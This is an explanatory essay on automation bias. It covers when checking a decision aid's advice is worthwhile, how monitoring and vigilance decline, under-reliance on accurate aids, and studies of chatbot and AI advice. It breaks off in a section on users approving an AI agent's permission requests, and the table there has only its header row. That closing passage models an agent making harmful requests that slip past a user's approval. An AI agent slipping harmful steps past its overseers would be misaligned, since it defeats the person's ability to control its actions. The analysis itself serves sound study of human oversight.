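The experiments on automation bias counted how often people followed wrong advice that they could have caught. But checking takes time, and people who check a good aid's advice usually find nothing wrong. Some avoidable errors do too little harm to justify the checking needed to prevent them. A person was therefore wrong to accept a bad recommendation only if it would have been worth checking all recommendations of that kind.

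### A rule for checking

A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check catches the error, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the time a check takes. The left side is the average loss that one check prevents. For the pharmacist with 200 prescriptions, p is 0.03, d is 0.9 and c is 2 minutes. Dividing c by pd, which is 0.027, gives about 74, so checking is worthwhile if catching an error saves more than about 74 minutes of work. Over the day, 400 minutes of checking prevent an average of 5.4 errors, or one error per 74 minutes.

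Some errors take less time than that to correct, perhaps 30 minutes if a patient notices the wrong dose at the counter. An error that sends someone to hospital takes far longer. The table shows how many minutes an average check saves, still assuming that it catches 90% of errors. Checking is worthwhile wherever the figure is above 2.

| Chance that the advice is wrong | Error costs 30 minutes | Error costs 2 hours | Error costs 40 hours |
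|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 1.1 | 21.6 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 3.2 | 64.8 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 10.8 | 216 |

If an aid is wrong 3% of the time, the pharmacist should accept its advice unchecked when an error would waste 30 minutes, but check it when an error would waste 2 hours. Advice from an aid that is wrong only once in a thousand cases is still worth checking when an error would waste a week's work.

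An average error rate can also hide large differences between cases. Suppose the aid is wrong on 1% of 160 routine prescriptions and 11% of 40 complicated ones, which again makes 6 errors. If an uncaught error wastes 2 hours, checking everything takes 400 minutes and saves 648, a net gain of 248. Checking only the complicated prescriptions takes 80 minutes and saves 475, a net gain of 395. This second policy is better even though it lets more errors through, and someone who looked only at those errors might call the pharmacist careless.

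How much harm a check does depends on what else the pharmacist could be doing. If ten people are waiting and one needs urgent treatment, 2 minutes of checking may do as much harm as 10 minutes on a quiet afternoon. Checking would then be worthwhile only for errors at least as harmful as losing about 370 minutes. A busy person may have good reason to check less, even if the aid is no more reliable than before.

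The rule also requires deciding whose losses to count. The pharmacist does the work of checking, but the patient suffers most of the harm from a wrong dose. A pharmacist who considers only their own time and reputation will check less than the patient would want.

### What a run of correct advice teaches

Users rarely know p and have to estimate it from experience. Suppose the pharmacist starts with no idea how good the aid is and treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of n correct recommendations in a row is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n correct ones followed by a wrong one is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next recommendation is wrong:

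estimated error rate = 1/(n + 2)

This is about 3% after 30 correct cases and 1% after 100.

The estimate after 30 cases is still very uncertain. An aid that is wrong 3% of the time has a 40% chance (0.97³⁰) of giving 30 correct answers in a row. Under the same prior, the true error rate still has a 5% chance of being above 9%. Lowering that limit to 3% takes about 100 correct cases in a row.

People often draw conclusions from much less evidence. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes a near miss on a railway near Doncaster in 2015. Track workers had walked back from their site without incident while trains were running, and assumed they could safely do so again after lunch. They had no decision aid, but a user who trusts a program after a few good answers reasons the same way.

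Only checked cases supply this evidence. If the pharmacist checks 30 recommendations, finds them all correct and accepts the next 170 unchecked, the estimated error rate should stay at 1/32, or 3.1%. A pharmacist who counts all 200 as correct because nothing seemed to go wrong will estimate 1/202, or 0.5%. If an error wastes 2 hours, checking saves time on average at 3.1% but not at 0.5%, so counting the unchecked cases would wrongly lead the pharmacist to stop checking. A patient may later report an error, but many errors are never discovered this way.

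A check can therefore catch an error and also help show how good the aid is, but the rule leaves out the value of that information. Checking many early cases can be worthwhile for this reason, even if the rule alone would not justify each check. The plan of checking the first 50 prescriptions and then one in five does roughly this, and the later checks let the pharmacist keep learning.

### How often to monitor a machine

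Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000, and Moray again in 2003, that researchers can infer complacency only if a person supervising a machine checks it less often than would be optimal. A missed fault is not enough evidence, because even someone who monitors optimally has to look elsewhere some of the time.

An invented example shows how many faults an ideal monitor can miss. A pharmacist supervises a dispensing machine that develops a fault once every 400 minutes on average. Each look takes 1 minute, and each minute that a fault goes unnoticed creates 2 minutes of extra work. If the pharmacist looks every T minutes, a fault lasts T/2 minutes on average before the pharmacist sees it. The total cost per minute is

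1/T + T/400

The first term is the loss from looking, and the second is the loss from undetected faults. Their sum is smallest when T is 20 minutes. Even at this best interval, an experimenter who gave the pharmacist 5 minutes to notice each fault would record a miss rate of 75%. If the machine failed once every 1,600 minutes, the best interval would rise to 40 minutes.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey accept the need for a standard and define complacency as monitoring below some optimum, with a visible effect on how the system performs. They also describe it as detecting fewer malfunctions under automation than under manual control. This is more practical because researchers can measure it without calculating an optimum, and few workplaces can weigh the effort of every check against the harm from every missed fault. But detecting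 fewer malfunctions does not show that people monitor too little. A pharmacist would notice most faults at once when filling every bottle by hand, but would still be right to check the machine only every 20 minutes when it fills them.

The 1993 monitoring experiment is a better comparison, because people using automation of variable reliability detected far more failures than people using automation of constant reliability, while doing the same other tasks. The constant-reliability group could probably have monitored more closely. Whether they should have depends on how much the extra monitoring would have interfered with their other work.

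*A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* calculated the best monitoring strategy for a flight simulation with several tasks. Unlike in the dispensing example, this strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so whether reliability justifies less checking depends on how the modeller sets up the costs. Applied to earlier experimental data, the model showed that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently but became more efficient over time. The paper describes this as inconsistent with complacency, which should have made monitoring worse as people grew used to the system. However, monitoring can improve and still fall short of the optimum, so the result is better evidence that neglect did not grow than that people monitored enough.

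Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 conference paper Aerossurance discusses, would drop the word "complacency" and ask whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. Someone who fails to see it has misjudged p or L, and information about the aid's errors may help. Someone who accepts it may have judged p and L correctly but found c too high, and is more likely to need extra time or fewer tasks.

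### How a sensible policy can fail

A policy that was reasonable when the user adopted it can become a bad one if the aid changes. Suppose 200 checks have found no errors, and then a software update makes the aid wrong 10% of the time. Three of the next 30 checks find an error. With a uniform prior, the estimated error rate after k errors in n checks is (k + 1)/(n + 2). A pharmacist who pools all 230 checks gets 4/232, or 1.7%, while one who counts only the checks since the update gets 4/32, or 12.5%. If an error wastes 2 hours, checking saves time on average when the error rate is above about 1.9%. The first pharmacist will therefore keep accepting advice unchecked, while the second will start checking all of it. A longer record without errors would make the pooled estimate respond even more slowly to the change.

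Habit can have the same effect on people who never make an estimate. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a computer model made of simple connected units. Such models usually learn by strengthening or weakening the connections between units. The model reproduced several experimental findings, including basic complacency and the effects of variable reliability, task complexity, and returning control to the operator from time to time. If this kind of learning is enough to produce complacency, people may learn not to check without ever deciding that checking is too much trouble, and the habit may continue after the original reasons no longer apply.

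The rule also assumes that d stays the same, but people who keep looking for a rare error become less likely to see it. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour.

Grier (2003) attributes missed signals to prolonged, effortful attention, rather than to work so easy that people's minds go blank. Vigilance tasks impose a heavy workload, and people report more fatigue, restlessness and headaches as a watch goes on. This explanation resembles the idea of a drained mental resource, which fared badly in the research on decision fatigue. But detection declines whether or not the explanation is right, and a pharmacist whose attention lapses will still miss errors.

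Rarity alone makes errors harder to find. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare.

If checking advice works in the same way, d falls as the aid improves. At an error rate of 1%, catching 70% of errors instead of 90% raises the loss at which checking is worthwhile from 222 to 286 minutes. A better aid would still leave fewer errors overall. With Wolfe's figures, cutting the aid's error rate from 10% to 1% would reduce uncaught errors from 1.6 to 0.3 per 100 cases. Comparing a dose with a patient's record is more structured than searching a cluttered picture, so d may fall less in that task.

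Checking catches fewer errors when the user and the aid make the same mistakes. Both may find the same patients difficult, or both may rely on a record that omits an allergy. The pharmacist's 90% chance of catching an error was based on the assumption that their mistakes were unrelated. If the chance is only 40%, a full day of checking finds 2.4 of the aid's 6 errors instead of 5.4.

Shared mistakes also distort what the pharmacist learns from checking, because an error that both the pharmacist and the aid make looks like a correct answer. With an aid that is wrong 3% of the time, the pharmacist would find an error in only 1.2% of checks. The chance of finding no errors in 30 checks would be 70%, compared with 40% if the pharmacist caught every error. Checking more cases in the same way would not solve this. The pharmacist would need another source, such as a laboratory result or a conversation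 with the patient.

### People who use aids too little

In many laboratory tasks, people would do better if they followed the aid more. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, showed participants images made of blue and orange dots and asked which colour was more common. The judgment was hard because each dot in a mostly blue image had only a 52% chance of being blue. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its own answer, and in some experiments it also indicated how strong its evidence was.

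To judge how well people used the aid, Bartlett and McCarley needed to know how well an ideal user with the same eyesight would do. They measured how well each participant could tell the colours apart without help, using a standard statistic called sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

If "blue" is the answer to detect, the hit rate is the share of blue images that a person calls blue, and the false-alarm rate is the share of orange images that they call blue. The function z converts each share into standard deviations. Someone who is right about 77% of the time on both colours has a d′ of 1.5, and the aid has a d′ of about 2.95. (The d in the checking rule is a different quantity.)

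When the aid gives only an answer, the ideal user disagrees only if their own evidence against that answer outweighs the aid's evidence for it. If the aid answers "blue", the odds are 93 to 7 that the image is blue, so the user should answer "orange" only if their own impression favours orange by more than about 13 to 1. A person with a d′ of 1.5 would have an impression that strong in fewer than 2% of cases.

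An ideal user can do better if the aid also reveals the strength of its evidence. The user then averages the two impressions and gives more weight to the more sensitive judge. If their errors are independent, the combined sensitivity is

d′ combined = √(d′ user² + d′ aid²)

For this user and aid, that gives about 3.31. The table compares several ways of using the aid, with figures calculated for a person who is right 77% of the time without it.

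| How the person uses the aid | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 77% |
| Tosses a coin whenever they disagree | 85% |
| Requires contrary evidence suited to an aid that is right 80% of the time | 91.6% |
| Follows it in a random 93% of cases, otherwise judges alone | 91.9% |
| Always follows it | 93% |
| Requires the right amount of contrary evidence | 93.5% |
| Combines both impressions in the best proportions | 95.1% |

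Always following this aid is close to the best anyone could do with its answers alone. Yet participants' sensitivity came closest to the two least efficient of the seven models Bartlett and McCarley compared. Participants did about equally well whether the aid gave graded information or a plain answer.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested whether this waste grows as aids become more useful. Its 127 participants did a signal detection task with and without an aid. The aid's reliability and the task's difficulty varied between groups. Performance with the aid was always below the optimum, and fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The researchers conclude that people don't increase their dependence enough when the aid is better or they need it more.

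The third row of the table shows how this can happen. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, and a person requires the right amount of contrary evidence before overruling it. They get 84.8% of answers right, the best possible result with that aid. If the aid improves to 93% and the person keeps the same standard, their accuracy rises to 91.6%. That is below the optimum of 93.5%, and also below the 93% they would get by accepting every answer without judging the images themselves.

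*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a 2022 paper on the same kind of task, describes the usual explanation as a "sluggish" strategy, in which people adjust toward the aid's advice but not far enough. Bartlett and McCarley warn that the evidence for this is less conclusive than it looks, because any strategy that leads people to agree with the aid more often than not, even tossing a coin when they disagree with it, will produce an apparent adjustment.

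### Why both failures can be real

These experiments do not contradict the research on automation bias, because the two kinds of study give people different information. In Skitka's simulator, people could settle any doubt by glancing at a gauge, so the best policy was to check. In the dot task, participants had only their own uncertain impression to compare with the aid's advice, so the best policy was mostly to defer to it.

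A person can also make both mistakes with the same aid. A pharmacist might reject good advice on doses they feel sure about and accept bad advice on unfamiliar ones. Their average acceptance rate could look right even though they relied on the aid in the wrong cases.

The dot task also shows that a low rate of commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, can result from relying on the aid too little. The user in the second-last row of the table follows about 84% of the aid's wrong answers, because most of them do not produce a strong enough contrary impression. The user who rejects advice on too little contrary evidence follows only 57% of the wrong answers, but also rejects more of the right ones and does worse overall.

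### Deference as a fault or a risk

A pharmacist who accepts a dose unchecked because the aid is reliable may not have reasoned badly, even if the dose turns out to be wrong. Philosophers disagree about what would justify the pharmacist's belief that the dose was correct. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, so trusting a highly accurate aid could be enough. Evidentialists hold that justification depends on the person's evidence, so the pharmacist would also need some reason to think the aid is accurate, such as a record of checked cases.

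There is a similar disagreement about the word "bias". *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) contrasts a functional account with a norm-theoretic one. On the functional account, biases are assumptions that help people cope with too many possibilities, so a tendency to accept an aid's advice is neither good nor bad in itself. The norm-theoretic account defines a bias as a systematic departure from a genuine standard, so calling the tendency a bias already implies a fault.

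Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two such faults. In weak automation bias, a person follows the aid without consulting easily accessible evidence that contradicts it. They regard this as negligence. In strong automation bias, the person has considered that evidence and follows the aid anyway. They call this epistemic deference, which means treating another agent's judgment as more credible than one's own simply because it comes from that agent.

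Neither charge applies every time someone accepts advice without checking it. Jovchevski and his co-authors count evidence as accessible only if a person with the expertise for the role could recognise the contradiction with appropriate effort. They exclude evidence that would take unreasonable time to find and errors that result from an unreasonable workload. They also accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it is much better than people at a task that people cannot verify, or could verify only very slowly. Their account is therefore compatible with the checking rule, although it does not quantify what is unreasonable.

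Strong automation bias is harder to establish. A person who abandons their own judgment may have had little confidence in it, in which case following a better judge seems sensible. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that low confidence does not make trusting the aid appropriate. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people with such incomes, but defers because the system has generally been accurate.

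The example is persuasive because the officer knows a reason to distrust this particular rating and ignores it. In the checking rule, this means using the average p when the p for this applicant is higher. That would be a mistake even if the rating turned out to be right. If the officer had no such reason, a wrong decision would tell us little about the officer's reasoning, since even the ideal user in the dot task follows most of the aid's wrong answers.

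Some people seem to respond to the source of advice as well as its content. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which participants judged whether another player would cooperate and then received advice. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. This is evidence of deference to AI, but to call it excessive, we would need to know how accurate the participants had reason to think the AI was.

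People sometimes follow a decision aid's advice without believing it is reliable. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, many respondents did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute this to institutional incentives, not automation bias. Such a judge may have an accurate view of the tool and still follow it too often, because the judge's own losses differ from the defendant's.

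Jovchevski and colleagues also object that strong automation bias interferes with people's autonomy and with a duty to exercise human judgment in high-stakes decisions. This objection would remain even if the bias caused few errors. The argument about duty is strongest where others depend on the user for a second opinion. If a hospital requires a pharmacist's approval because it wants an independent check, a pharmacist who only passes on the aid's answer has not done what the hospital asked, however accurate the aid is. If the checking rule shows that the approval step is a poor use of time, the hospital could drop the requirement, but until it does, doctors and patients will assume that someone has looked at the dose.

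## What studies of AI advice show

Most experiments on automation bias used flight simulators, alarms or prescribing alerts, where the aid advises on one narrow task. An AI chatbot can give a fluent answer to almost any question, and its users seldom know how often it is wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that automation bias persists with these newer tools, and that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether users are accountable for the result.

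To test the effort-based explanation, researchers have to vary the load on people or compare their early decisions with their late ones, as well as count how often people accept an AI's wrong advice.

### Mental shortcuts as a predictor

Bengio and colleagues state that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias, and cite two works. *Accountability and Automation Bias*, an experiment published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, tested whether people make fewer errors with an aid when they have to answer for their performance. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review presents a model based on attention.

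The accountability experiment and the attention model both fit the idea that people save effort, but they only indirectly support the claim that a preference for saving effort predicts an error. To show that, researchers would normally measure the preference in each person and check whether people with a stronger preference make the error more often. A recent study of chatbots is a more direct test because it included a questionnaire on how much people enjoy thinking.

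### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people short problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In a problem of this type, a pot and its lid might cost $22 together, with the pot costing $20 more than the lid. Many people would answer that the lid costs $2, but it costs $1, because a $2 lid would make the pot $22 and the pair $24.

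In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven problems in a laboratory. About two-thirds of them had a chatbot on the screen, which they could use or ignore for each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Participants with the chatbot opened it for slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

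| Situation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 80% figure overstates the harm, because the problems mislead people even without a chatbot. Out of 100 problems that the chatbot got wrong, participants opened the chat for about 53 and followed its advice on 42, but they got only 14 fewer right than people without a chatbot. If the chatbot affected only those who opened it, they would have gotten roughly two-thirds of those 42 problems wrong anyway.

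People with the chatbot also did slightly better overall. If the chatbot was right half of the time, the figures in the table give an average of 51% correct, compared with 46% without it. If people used it the same way, having the chatbot would improve their results whenever it was right on more than about 36% of the problems. Participants could still have done better by checking its answers, since adding up the prices of the pot and the lid takes a few seconds.

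Participants with the chatbot also had little sense of when it had misled them. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it. Chatbot users who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

The questionnaire measured need for cognition, and a low score was the experiment's closest measure of a preference for mental shortcuts. People with low scores used the chatbot more often and got fewer problems right when the chatbot was wrong. But among people who had opened the chat, need for cognition did not reliably predict whether they followed its answer (odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.51). Trust in AI did predict this, with an odds ratio of 3.47 for following wrong answers. In a second experiment, trust again predicted both opening the chat and following its answer, while need for cognition did not significantly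 predict either.

A dislike of thinking may therefore have more effect on whether people ask for advice than on whether they check it. This supports the effort-based explanation less strongly than the phrase "strong predictor" suggests, although the wide interval does not rule out a real effect.

According to the broader theory behind these experiments, AI is a third mode of thinking that is now as influential as intuition and deliberation (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). The results do not depend on that theory, because people would behave the same way if they simply regarded the chatbot as a well-informed source.

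### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people were right or wrong, but a cautious person can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice changes how often people do so. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform. They could leave any question blank or write that they did not know.

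The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the language model almost always got them wrong. Participants in the AI groups could ask for the model's answer in the first four experiments and saw it automatically in the last. Three of the experiments also included groups who gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer.

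| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

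People with access to the AI almost never declined to answer. They also gave fewer correct answers, so the advice did more than fill gaps in their knowledge. In experiment 3, without money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 11%, so the AI must have changed at least 17 in every 100 answers from right to wrong.

Having money at stake made people more careful, but it did not shrink the AI's effect on declining. In experiment 3, the gap between the groups with and without AI was 30 percentage points when nothing was at stake and 33 when money was. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money, but they found no significant interaction in any of the three experiments. Money did reduce how often people asked for advice, from 5.3 to 4.5 of the six questions in experiment 3, and it changed how often those with AI were right.

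Participants' remaining trust in the AI cost them money. Based on the averages for experiment 3, a participant playing for money lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it, while leaving every question blank would have lost them nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. Their argument fits the outcome, but participants could not know that the researchers had picked questions on which the model would fail. Participants could expect to gain money by answering whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, so someone who thought the AI would be right on 70% of such questions would expect to gain an average of 4 cents per answer. Expecting that level of accuracy was not absurd, since several leading models the researchers also tried often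 answered all but the hardest question correctly.

The results also fit poorly with the simplest effort-based explanation, that people choose whatever takes the least work. Leaving a question blank took no effort, while using the AI meant requesting an answer, reading it and typing a reply. In the groups with no money at stake, participants used the AI for about five of the six questions, although there was no penalty for leaving a question blank. A narrower version of the explanation fits better. Participants apparently wanted to give an answer, perhaps because they thought a survey required one, and using the AI was the easiest way to produce it.

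### Time pressure and wrong advice

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people who were short of time did not follow wrong advice more often, although they should have if load pushes people towards acceptance. The 485 participants solved the same kind of problem, and about half had only 30 seconds for each. Those who opened the chat followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. They followed its right answers less often with the limit, 67.4% of the time compared with 80.3%.

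The time limit made the problems harder, lowering accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. But it also made the chatbot harder to use, because participants had to consult it, read the reply and enter an answer before time ran out. For someone in a hurry, it may have been quickest to write down the first number that came to mind. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about advice that is already on the screen, where accepting it would be quicker than thinking.

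*Stuck on Suggestions* tested how 28 trained pathology experts used an AI's estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Each expert assessed 20 images alone and, two weeks later, assessed them again with the AI's estimates. Both times, half of the images had a time limit. The AI improved accuracy overall and reduced the effect of the time limit. But in 7% of consultations, a wrong estimate from the AI led an expert to abandon a correct judgment. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

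The time limit did not raise this rate. It did make the resulting errors larger, because experts moved further towards the AI's figure. Researchers who study advice often measure such movement as follows:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. Suppose the right figure is 40%, two experts both start with an estimate of 42%, and the AI's estimate is 70%. If the first expert gives the advice a weight of 0.4, they end at about 53%, and if the second gives it a weight of 0.6, they end at about 59%. If any estimate within 10 points counts as correct, each expert has overturned one correct judgment, so a count of overturned judgments would not show that the second made the bigger mistake.

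The researchers used a related statistical model to estimate each figure's influence. The AI's estimate counted nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and it counted for more when time was short. They describe this as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a figure one has been shown.

Experts who relied on the AI more when they were hurried may have been making a sensible adjustment rather than showing a bias. If two judges are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best estimate is their average, which gives each a weight of 0.5. A time limit makes the expert less accurate but does not affect the AI. If the standard deviation of the expert's errors rises from 10 to 12 points while the AI's stays at 10, the best weight for the AI rises from 0.5 to 144/(144 + 100), or 0.59. Relying more on the AI still led to larger errors whenever it was badly wrong.

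The experiment was also too small to show whether time pressure makes overturned judgments more common. If the 7% refers to all 560 estimates made with the AI, it is about 39 cases, or some 20 with a time limit and 20 without. A few of these may be ordinary variation, since an expert who assesses the same image twice, two weeks apart, will not always give the same figure. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one earlier study, on another task, in which people depended on automation more under time pressure and another in which they depended on it less.

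### When the burden of advice leads people to ignore it

People have to process advice, and those who find that burdensome may take less of it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) draws on several findings of this kind. In one study, radiologists in two of three departments found AI recommendations so demanding to deal with that they stopped using them. Doctors accept fewer alerts when they receive a great many. In research on algorithmic advice, people took less advice when it was harder to process.

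Wolczynski and colleagues asked participants to make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI's help. The AI advised one group on every decision and the other on a random selection of them, so the advice was equally good in both groups. Participants never learned whether their own decisions or the AI's advice had been right.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of the AI's advice as the decisions went on, although all of it was sound. When the AI advised only some of the time, their acceptance declined less and was higher overall. Selective advice tended to reduce acceptance among people who rated their knowledge as low. The researchers attribute the difference to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's recommendation with one's own view, which selective advice reduced for the self-rated experts.

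This is one of the few AI experiments to report how acceptance changes over repeated decisions, and the change goes against premise 3. If the self-rated experts were tiring, they were falling back on their own judgment. They received no feedback, so they cannot have learned that the advice was bad. But they may have come to think so, because people who are confident in their own view tend to count each disagreement as the AI's mistake. The researchers also measured the burden but did not vary it independently, so its role is less certain than the effect of selective advice.

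These results may conflict with other experiments because the quickest way to decide depends on whether the user already has an answer. Suppose one user needs a minute to form a view and another forms one at a glance. Reading a recommendation takes 5 seconds, and working out why it differs from one's own view takes another 30. The first user can accept the recommendation after reading it and save most of a minute. The second can ignore it and spend no extra time, while considering it properly would take 35 seconds. Under load, the first user should therefore accept more advice and the second should accept less.

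*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* describes the same split between overloaded users who accept whatever the AI recommends and those who avoid using it. According to the survey, nobody yet understands why. The difference may depend on whether users already have an answer when they see the advice. Researchers could test this by asking some participants to decide before they see the advice and others only afterwards, while varying the load in both groups.

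### Experts and the source of the advice

Experts should be less prone to automation bias than novices, because they more often have a view of their own. The pathology results fit this, since experts relied on the AI less if they had more experience or were more confident when working alone. According to the survey, people who know a field well can often decide from the raw data, such as a patient's measurements.

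More broadly, the survey finds conflicting evidence across 37 studies of how people use AI to analyse data and make decisions. Some found automation bias, others found little or none, and among those that found it, estimates of its size and explanations of its causes differed. Differences in how much the AI automated do not explain these disagreements. Even among studies in which the AI suggested a single option for the user to accept or reject, researchers disagreed about whether experts showed the bias. The survey attributes the differing results to vague descriptions of tasks, tasks without a realistic context, and too few tests with the system's intended users. A student who guesses at a diagnosis in an online study has no independent answer to defend, so such studies may exaggerate how readily a doctor would accept the same advice.

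*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians used a language model while making diagnoses and showed statistically significant automation bias when the model was wrong. The trial is stronger evidence about professional work than a quiz on film details, because the physicians had the training to recognise a bad diagnosis. However, statistical significance does not indicate how many diagnoses changed.

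van Zyl also reports that reviews from 2025 found automation bias to be more common under time pressure. The experiments by Shaw and Nave and in pathology do not show such an increase in how often people follow wrong advice, so the claim probably holds for some tasks and not others.

People may also respond to the label on the advice. Goulas and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026) found that graders treated advice differently when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. Accepting a suggested grade takes the same effort whoever suggested it, so this difference must come from what people believe about the source. There may be a similar difference across studies. People usually move about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice, according to research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions*, whereas general practitioners who used an AI to assess cancer risk moved about 54% of the way.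 The tasks and the quality of the advice also differed, so the label may explain only part of that gap.

### From a few questions to months of work

The experiments with wrong advice were short. The most decisions that the researchers report for any one person in the table is 20. A pharmacist who reviews 200 prescriptions in an eight-hour day makes that many in the first 50 minutes.

| Study | Decisions per person with AI | Was some advice wrong? | What the researchers varied |
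|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | Up to 7 | Yes | Accuracy of the AI, time pressure, incentives with feedback |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 6 | Yes, nearly all | Access to the AI, money at stake |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | 20 | Yes | Access to the AI, time pressure |
| Wolczynski and colleagues | A series | No | How often the AI gave advice |

Short experiments could understate or exaggerate automation bias at work. Over months, people may stop checking because the AI is usually right, or they may learn which of its answers to distrust. Bengio and colleagues note that few studies have followed people's interactions with AI over long periods, and that researchers have little data on how people use these systems in practice.

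Some data annotators, who label images or text, are paid to review an AI's suggestions over and over. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a task of this kind. According to a summary by Bengio and colleagues, participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The first finding is better evidence that effort matters than a correlation with personality would be, because it links acceptance to the work that disagreeing requires.

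Finding a mistake and correcting it take separate effort. Suppose an annotator needs 10 seconds to see that a label is wrong and another 40 seconds to fix it. An annotator who sees the mistake and leaves it will produce the same record as one who never looked, but only the one who never looked shows automation bias. Making errors easier to spot would help that annotator, but not the one who already saw the mistake.

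Long use of an AI can also change how well people check. Van Zyl describes a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies (bowel examinations). After they had worked with an AI that pointed out suspicious growths, their unaided detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) fell from 28% to 22%, a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. Bengio and colleagues, who say the doctors had used the AI for three months, give the drop as about 6%, which should be 6 percentage points.

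If the AI caused the decline, people's checks become less likely to catch errors the longer they use the system, so they would miss more of its mistakes even if they checked as often as before. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could have contributed. It also measured what doctors found without the AI, not whether they accepted its wrong advice.

The amount of work to check may also grow. In a July 2026 study, He and colleagues followed 802 software developers whose output of code for review doubled. If reviewers have no more hours than before, each change gets half as much of their time. They might then miss more errors even if they are not tired and do not trust the AI too much. The increase in output does not show that reviewers accepted more bad code. To establish that, researchers would need to know how many faults the code contained and how many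 the reviewers found.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

Approving an AI agent's actions may be the closest everyday match to the four-premise explanation. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. Some agents ask the user for permission before certain steps. These requests favour approval because the user may see dozens of them in an afternoon, can approve each with one click, and has to read and understand a command to find a reason to refuse.

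But a very high approval rate, like the pharmacist's acceptance rate, would be weak evidence of automation bias, because the user asked for the task and wants most of the steps. Suppose an agent makes 500 requests in a week, 5 of them harmful. Fifty of the requests are to delete files or send data elsewhere, including 4 of the 5 harmful ones. A user who reads a harmful request has a 90% chance of recognising the harm, and a user who reads a harmless one never refuses it.

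| What the user reads | Requests read | Harmful actions approved, on average | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
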